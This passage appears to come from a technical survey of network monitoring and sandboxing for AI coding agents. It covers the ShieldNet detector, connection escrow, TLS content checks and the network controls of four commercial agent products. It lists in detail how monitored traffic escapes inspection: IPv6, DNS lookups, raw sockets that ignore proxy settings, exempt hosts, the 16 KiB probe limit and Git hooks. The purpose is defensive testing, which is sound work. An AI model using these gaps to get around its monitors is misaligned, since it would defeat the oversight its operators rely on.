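| Ramparts | Tool, without running it | 12.4% | 0.172 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Inputs and outputs | 2.2% | 0.051 | 11.45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Inputs and outputs | 1.3% | 0.027 | 10.58% |
| Suricata | Traffic | 0.0% | 0.062 | 68.64% |
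| Safe-NID | Traffic | 100.0% | 0.974 | 40.15% |
| GPT-4.1 | Events | 34.4% | 0.908 | 39.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | Events | 26.7% | 0.838 | 32.03% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | Events | 94.2% | 0.884 | 22.58% |
| ShieldNet | Events | 2.2% | 0.998 | 21.38% |

For individual runs, ShieldNet had a false-alarm rate of 0.8% and an F1 of 0.995. It also did well on 17 unfamiliar server categories and on three attack techniques absent from its training data, with F1 scores between 0.949 and 0.982 on those techniques.

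The F1 scores can mislead. Safe-NID reached 0.974 by flagging every tool, benign or malicious. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of cases that are malicious, so a score of 0.974 means that about 95% of the test cases were malicious. With so few benign cases, false alarms barely lower the score.

On a real machine, the proportions would be reversed. If ten of 10,000 tool runs were malicious, a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would produce about 80 false alarms and at most ten correct ones. That might be acceptable for choosing which runs to investigate, but it would be hard to justify blocking runs on these alarms alone.

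The best evidence for decryption comes from a test of ShieldNet without it. The false-alarm rate rose from 2.2% to 89.6% because ShieldNet flagged ordinary encrypted agent traffic as stolen data. F1 fell only to 0.977, again showing how little it reflects false alarms. When Yuan and colleagues also removed the step that turns packets into events, the false-alarm rate was 38.6% and F1 fell to 0.829. The raw packets no longer fitted into the model's input, so the researchers had to cut some off.

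A more serious doubt is that the model may have learned to recognise a signal the researchers added to the attacks, as well as the attacks themselves. To confirm that each attack had run, they added a harmless signal, such as a ping, to its code and kept only the malicious runs in which the signal appeared. They don't report removing it before training or testing, and the published trace of the time tool includes a ping to the same device. The model's success with unfamiliar techniques doesn't rule this out, since those attacks included the signal too. The test without decryption is some evidence against it, because a model that relied only on pings would not have needed the decrypted requests. Removing the signal and repeating the tests would answer the question.

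Yuan and colleagues also made detection easier by keeping only attack techniques that left a recognisable pattern in the traffic, so the results are little evidence of how well it would work on a tool that hides stolen data in requests it would normally send. They don't report a separate false-alarm rate for tools whose job is to upload files, which would be the closest test of the upload (C). They connected Claude Code to malicious servers to demonstrate live detection, but give no error rates for that setting.

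ShieldNet can't detect purely local actions such as the file deletion (D), and Yuan and colleagues propose adding records from the host. Its parser also discards some traffic as unrelated to the tool, including package-manager updates. In the bug-fix example, that filter might remove the package installation (B), so a defender adopting the design should check what it discards.

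## Combined designs, products and their tests

Many monitoring products combine layers, as ShieldNet does. In the usual design, the operating system blocks all outbound connections except those to a proxy, which inspects each request and either forwards or blocks it.

### A single exit through the proxy

If the operating system blocks all network connections except those to the proxy, a program that ignores its proxy setting fails visibly instead of sending unrecorded traffic. The proxy can decrypt the requests it receives and refuse them. AgentBouncer uses this arrangement for the traffic of the agent's tools, and it stopped about nine in ten attacks in its developers' tests.

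The drawback is that harmless programs fail as well. In *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a post on Docker's forum, a user describes an agent whose documentation search failed with a certificate error because the container didn't trust the proxy's certificate. The agent switched to its web search tool, which worked, and the user concluded that the network policy was working. If the web search ran on the provider's servers, as Claude Code's does, its success showed only that model calls were getting through.

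### Approving one connection at a time

A proxy's approval usually applies to a host. According to Anthropic, when a user of Claude Code's sandbox approves a host, it stays allowed for the rest of the session. If the user approved files.example so the agent could download test data, a script in a newly installed package could later upload to the same host without a new approval.

Connection escrow, which Gopalakrishna published in October 2026, requires a separate approval for every connection. It runs on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers in groups called pods, and the agent shares a pod with the tools it starts. A connection goes through five steps:

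1. A process in the pod calls connect. An eBPF program in the kernel records the destination, the process and the socket's cookie, a number that identifies this one socket. It then replaces the destination with the address of an interceptor on the same machine.
2. The interceptor uses the cookie to look up the process, a hash of its executable and the identity of the pod.
3. It waits up to 150 milliseconds for the first bytes, which normally contain an HTTP request line or an SNI, and holds them.
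4. It sends this information to a verifier, a separate program with its own signing key. The verifier returns a signed decision that names the cookie and includes a hash of the destination and the first bytes.
5. If the decision is an approval, is still valid and arrives before the deadline, the interceptor opens the connection and forwards the held bytes. Otherwise it resets the agent's connection, and the destination never receives a packet.

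Each approval works once. The agent can't save one for later or use it for a different socket. It can't request one from the verifier either, because the interceptor also holds that connection and the verifier always refuses it.

Gopalakrishna tested the design with 36 checks. In each, a process in a supervised group attempted something, and the test recorded what the destination received. The interceptor refused decisions that were forged, expired, already used or issued for another socket. When the verifier was stopped, it refused connections even to permitted destinations. Child processes didn't escape the hold, and a renamed copy of a program still had the same hash. All 36 checks passed, as did the 33 that apply to a version using packet-filter rules instead of eBPF. Because the same person wrote the system and the checks, the results are good evidence that the system works as intended,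 but not that it would withstand attacks its designer didn't anticipate.

In a test of 200 connections within one machine, the hold added a median delay of 4.3 milliseconds, and 5% of connections waited longer than 6.8 milliseconds. In a cluster test, six pods opened 600 connections and the median hold was 18 milliseconds. Either delay is negligible for an agent whose model calls take seconds.

However, the 4.3 milliseconds include only 24 microseconds for the decision, because the verifier was checking simple rules. AgentBouncer's language model takes 3.3 seconds per decision. With the one-second deadline from Gopalakrishna's tests, the interceptor would reset every connection before such a model returned a decision.

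Gopalakrishna also compared escrow with a proxy setting on a cluster. The agent's pod had HTTP_PROXY set to a proxy that refused everything. The agent made two requests to a forbidden service, one through an ordinary HTTP client and one through a socket it opened itself. Escrow stopped both requests, but the proxy stopped only the first, and the second reached the service with its data.

This confirms that a proxy setting alone can be bypassed. It doesn't show that escrow is better than a proxy behind a firewall, because a firewall rule that blocked every route out except the proxy would presumably have stopped the second request too. Escrow adds to that combination the approval of individual connections and a reliable record of which process opened each one.

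The prototype has several gaps that a defender would have to close:

- It holds only IPv4 connections, so IPv6 needs its own hook or a firewall rule.
- It holds TCP connections but not name lookups. A lookup of an attacker's domain name still reaches the attacker's name server through the cluster's resolver.
- If the agent starts before the eBPF program is attached to its pod, its first connection can escape the hold. The program has to be in place first.
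- All the tests ran on a single node (one machine in a cluster), and the interceptor is a single Python process. With 16 agents connecting at once, the median hold rose to 32 milliseconds.

### Holding the text as well as the connection

The connection check can't evaluate the upload (C), since the company permits the host and the file is encrypted. Gopalakrishna therefore added a content check that uses a library probe. The interceptor, which never has a key, holds the encrypted records while the probe supplies the plaintext and a classifier scores it.

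The first version held only the first record that carried application data. Once the classifier had approved it, the interceptor forwarded everything else on the connection unread. This was a design error, because HTTP clients commonly reuse a connection for several requests. With HTTP/2, the first record contains only a fixed opening message, not a request.

Gopalakrishna demonstrated the error with a Python program that used a shared OpenSSL library, a C program with its own copy of OpenSSL, and a Go program with Go's TLS code. Each sent a harmless GET request and then, on the same connection, a POST request with a string resembling a card number. With the first version of the check, the server received both requests from all three programs. With the corrected version, which holds every record until the classifier has scored the write that produced it, the server received only the GET.

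To do this, the interceptor has to identify where one write ends and the next begins. The probe reports the length of each write, and the interceptor calculates from the first record how many bytes encryption adds. In another test, a program wrote 40 KiB of harmless text, as in the model call (A), followed by a forbidden request. The interceptor released the three records of the first write and stopped the fourth, which contained the forbidden request.

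That test also shows that part of the original error remains. The probe copies at most 16 KiB of each write, so the classifier approved all 40 KiB after reading only the first 16. A password in the last 24 KiB would have passed. Gopalakrishna acknowledges the limit and suggests copying long writes in several pieces. Until that is done, a defender could refuse any write longer than the probe can copy, although this would block many model calls.

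The classifier is a placeholder. It scored the harmless request 0.001 and the forbidden one 0.999, which is almost no evidence of how it would handle real source code and logs. The content check has run only with TLS 1.2 and within one machine. Because it relies on a library probe, it is suitable only for honest agents that receive hostile input, and not for hostile code.

### Four products

Several vendors now build a similar barrier into their products. The table compares Claude Code's sandbox, GitHub Copilot's firewall, Docker Sandboxes (which run an agent in a small virtual machine) and the network proxy in OpenAI's Codex. It draws on Anthropic's and GitHub's documentation, Docker's *Isolation layers* and OpenAI's *Permissions*, all from the second half of 2026.

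| Product | What the control covers | What it leaves out | Does it read content? | If it can't start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Shell commands and their child processes | File and web tools, local tool servers, hooks | Not by default; an experimental setting decrypts traffic to insert credentials | Commands run without it, unless a setting forbids this |
| GitHub Copilot's firewall | Processes started through the Bash tool | Tool servers, setup steps | Rules can include a URL path | Not documented |
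| Docker Sandboxes | All TCP connections from the virtual machine | Local tool servers registered with Docker's gateway | Decrypts some traffic to insert credentials | Not documented, but the machine has no other route |
| Codex's network proxy | Local shell commands, if the proxy is on | Tool servers, connectors, browser use | Only with optional decryption rules | Codex refuses to run commands if the sandbox can't enforce the policy |

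All four leave some or all tool servers outside the barrier. The barrier therefore doesn't stop the tool server from deleting the file (D), and the malicious time tool from the ShieldNet tests could also have sent its requests from outside it. A defender can run the agent program and its tool servers in one container or virtual machine and put the firewall around all of them, as Anthropic recommends for Claude Code.

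**Claude Code.** The sandbox is off by default. When it is on, shell commands have no direct route to the network. curl and npm work through the proxy once the user has allowed the host, but most database drivers ignore the proxy variables and fail with errors such as "Network is unreachable". By default, the proxy checks only host names. The experimental setting network.tlsTerminate makes it decrypt traffic to replace stand-in credentials with real ones, as Hermes does. It can also re-sign most requests to Amazon's services with the real key, which solves a problem that Hermes doesn't. Anthropic says this setting doesn't filter content.

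A company that wants the text inspected has to run its own proxy on the machine and enter that proxy's port in Claude Code's settings. Claude Code's lists of allowed and forbidden hosts then stop applying to traffic sent to that proxy, so the company's proxy must enforce them. The settings have separate ports for HTTP and SOCKS. If the company sets only one, commands can still send traffic uninspected through the built-in proxy on the other.

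Two other defaults favour convenience by letting commands run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless failIfUnavailable is set. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside, and a rule that already allows curl commands also lets them rerun outside without a prompt. Setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false turns these retries off. Administrators can impose both settings on every user, but they also need to check the list of excluded commands, which always run outside the sandbox.

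**GitHub Copilot.** The firewall is on by default and permits common package registries, so the installation (B) would normally work. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, where a reviewer will read it. The warning gives the blocked address and the command responsible, which is unusually good attribution. Rules can permit one path on a host and not others. HTTPS encrypts the path, so the firewall must read at least that part of the request to enforce such a rule, but GitHub doesn't explain how. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall.

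**Docker Sandboxes.** Docker's *Architecture* describes a forward proxy for HTTP and HTTPS and a transparent proxy for other TCP traffic. The same policy applies to programs that ignore the proxy environment variables. The virtual machine blocks UDP by default, and its name resolver also enforces the policy.

A proxy can decrypt traffic without inspecting it. In March 2026, Docker's *Network policies* described a proxy that decrypted HTTPS by default but didn't examine the content. Its log gave only hosts, rules and request counts. Docker has since deprecated the commands that controlled it. Varlock, a company that makes a tool for managing secrets, says in its *Docker Sandboxes* documentation that the current version decrypts traffic only for hosts where it inserts credentials and passes other permitted traffic through.

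If the agent works directly on the developer's files, it can also leave behind code that later runs outside the virtual machine and its proxy. For example, it can write a Git hook, a script that runs on the developer's own machine when they next commit code. The hook doesn't appear in the usual list of changes. Docker advises developers to check for such files or to let the agent work on a private copy.

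**Codex** gives shell commands no network access by default. An administrator who turns on network access has to turn on the proxy separately. Without the proxy, commands can connect directly to any host, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In its own deployment, OpenAI turns the proxy on and limits web search to a stored index of pages.

The proxy's "limited" mode permits only requests that read data, such as GET. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, notes that the proxy can't tell a GET from a POST inside an encrypted tunnel unless it terminates TLS. Administrators can add rules that terminate TLS for chosen hosts. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI MITM Hooks*, reports that Codex then blocks any request to those hosts that matches no rule. Matching on the request body is reserved for a future release, so a rule could refuse all uploads to files.example but couldn't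 distinguish the test log from the list of passwords.

As documented, these products control where commands can connect, but none of them reads the body of an upload to decide whether to allow it. A company that needs to judge the upload (C) has to supply that check itself.

### The five actions compared

The next table shows how each layer handles the five actions in the bug-fix example. Each cell gives coverage, content and attribution, in that order. "Part" means the layer works only for some programs or identifies only part of the cause. "Report" means the monitor can read only the tool server's or provider's account of the action.

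The last column covers a design that combines a system-call log, a firewall with a single exit, and a proxy at that exit that terminates TLS. The last two columns apply to setups where all traffic reaches the proxy, every client trusts the local CA, and no host is exempt from decryption.

| Action | System calls | Library probe | Configured proxy, no decryption | Transparent proxy, no decryption | Proxy with TLS termination | Combination |
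|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call (A) | yes, no, part | part, yes, yes | part, no, part | yes, no, part | yes, yes, part | yes, yes, yes |
| Package installation (B) | yes, no, part | part, yes, part | part, no, part | yes, no, part | yes, yes, part | yes, yes, part |
| File upload (C) | yes, no, part | part, yes, part | part, no, part | yes, no, part | yes, yes, part | yes, yes, part |
| File deletion by tool server (D) | yes, yes, part | report | no | no | report | yes, yes, part |
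| Web search by provider (E) | no | report | no | no | report | report |

Adding layers improves coverage and content more than attribution, because the defender still has to infer which processes followed from which model request.

The table also makes the combination look better than it would be on a real machine. A single exempted host changes "yes, yes" to "yes, no" for every upload to it, and a forgotten IPv6 rule reduces coverage to "part". A defender has to test the setup to find such faults.

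### An acceptance test

The test sends harmless requests whose number the defender knows, and counts them both at the destination and in the monitor's log:

1. Set up a server that records every request, and permit its host in the monitor's rules.
2. List the runtimes and protocols the agent might use. Without the monitor, send one request for each combination to confirm that it arrives.
3. Turn the monitor on and have the agent send the same requests, each with a different random word in its body.
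4. Compare the server's record with the monitor's log.
5. Stop the proxy and repeat the requests. None should arrive.

Anthropic warns that commands a user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox, so the agent has to send the test requests itself. For Codex, OpenAI provides a command that runs any program under the sandbox.

Suppose the defender tests curl, Python, Node.js, Go, Java and Rust, each with HTTP/1.1 over IPv4, HTTP/1.1 over IPv6, HTTP/2 and HTTP/3. That makes 24 requests, with these invented results:

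| At the server | In the monitor's log | Requests | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived | Random word found | 12 | The monitor works |
| Arrived | Host name only | 1 | The host is exempt from decryption for one program |
| Arrived | Nothing | 2 | The firewall rule doesn't cover IPv6 |
| Didn't arrive | Refusal recorded | 6 | The firewall blocks HTTP/3, as intended |
| Didn't arrive | Failed handshake | 3 | Java doesn't trust the local CA |

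The monitor missed two of the 15 requests that arrived, a miss rate of about 13%. It failed to read three of the 15, or 20%. Dividing by all 24 requests would give a miss rate of only 8%, which is misleading because the other nine never left and so couldn't be missed. Without the server's record, the defender would have found 13 permitted requests in the log and no sign of the other two.

How much the 13% matters depends on which programs the defender is worried about. If an honest agent rarely uses IPv6, the monitor may miss far less than 13% of its actual traffic. Hostile code could use the uncovered route every time, so a defender worried about hostile code should treat even one miss as a failure.

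Sending one request per combination reveals permanent gaps but may not reveal occasional ones, such as events lost under heavy load. To test for occasional gaps, the defender can repeat a single request many times. If 300 requests arrive and all 300 are in the log, the true miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, provided misses are independent of each other.

A few extra requests check for faults described earlier. One is a second request on an open connection, which the first version of Gopalakrishna's content check would have missed. Another has a 40 KiB body with the random word at the end. Others should come from a tool server, a hook and the agent's own web tool, since most of the products don't cover these. For local actions such as the deletion (D), the defender can have a tool server delete a dummy file and then look for the file's path in the system-call log.

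### Removing live internet access

A defender can also avoid much of this work by giving the agent no live internet access. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its frontier models this way.

The change followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in August that it had immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then examined the remaining workloads one by one. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused great cost and delays to its research.

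For a coding agent, the change can be much easier to make. According to OpenAI, when Codex runs in its cloud, a setup phase with network access installs the packages the task needs. OpenAI then removes any secrets from the environment, and the agent works offline by default. In the bug-fix example, the installation (B) would move to the setup phase and the upload (C) would fail. The web search (E) could use a stored index instead of live pages, which reduces the risk that the agent reads a newly planted instruction. The model call (A) still has to reach the provider, and the deletion (D) needs no network, so the defender still needs a way to monitor both.

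The approach fails if the agent needs something that nobody prepared. A bug fix may require a package that the developer didn't expect, and someone then has to run the setup again or open the network. Tasks that consist of using outside services can't run offline at all.

Blocking internet access also means blocking indirect routes. An internal package mirror that fetches missing packages from the public registry on request is still a route to the internet, so the defender should fill it with approved packages in advance. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments and reduced standing privileges. It is also investing in automated tests in which models continually try to break through the boundaries. A defender with fewer resources can run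 the acceptance test from inside the offline environment and check that the server receives nothing.
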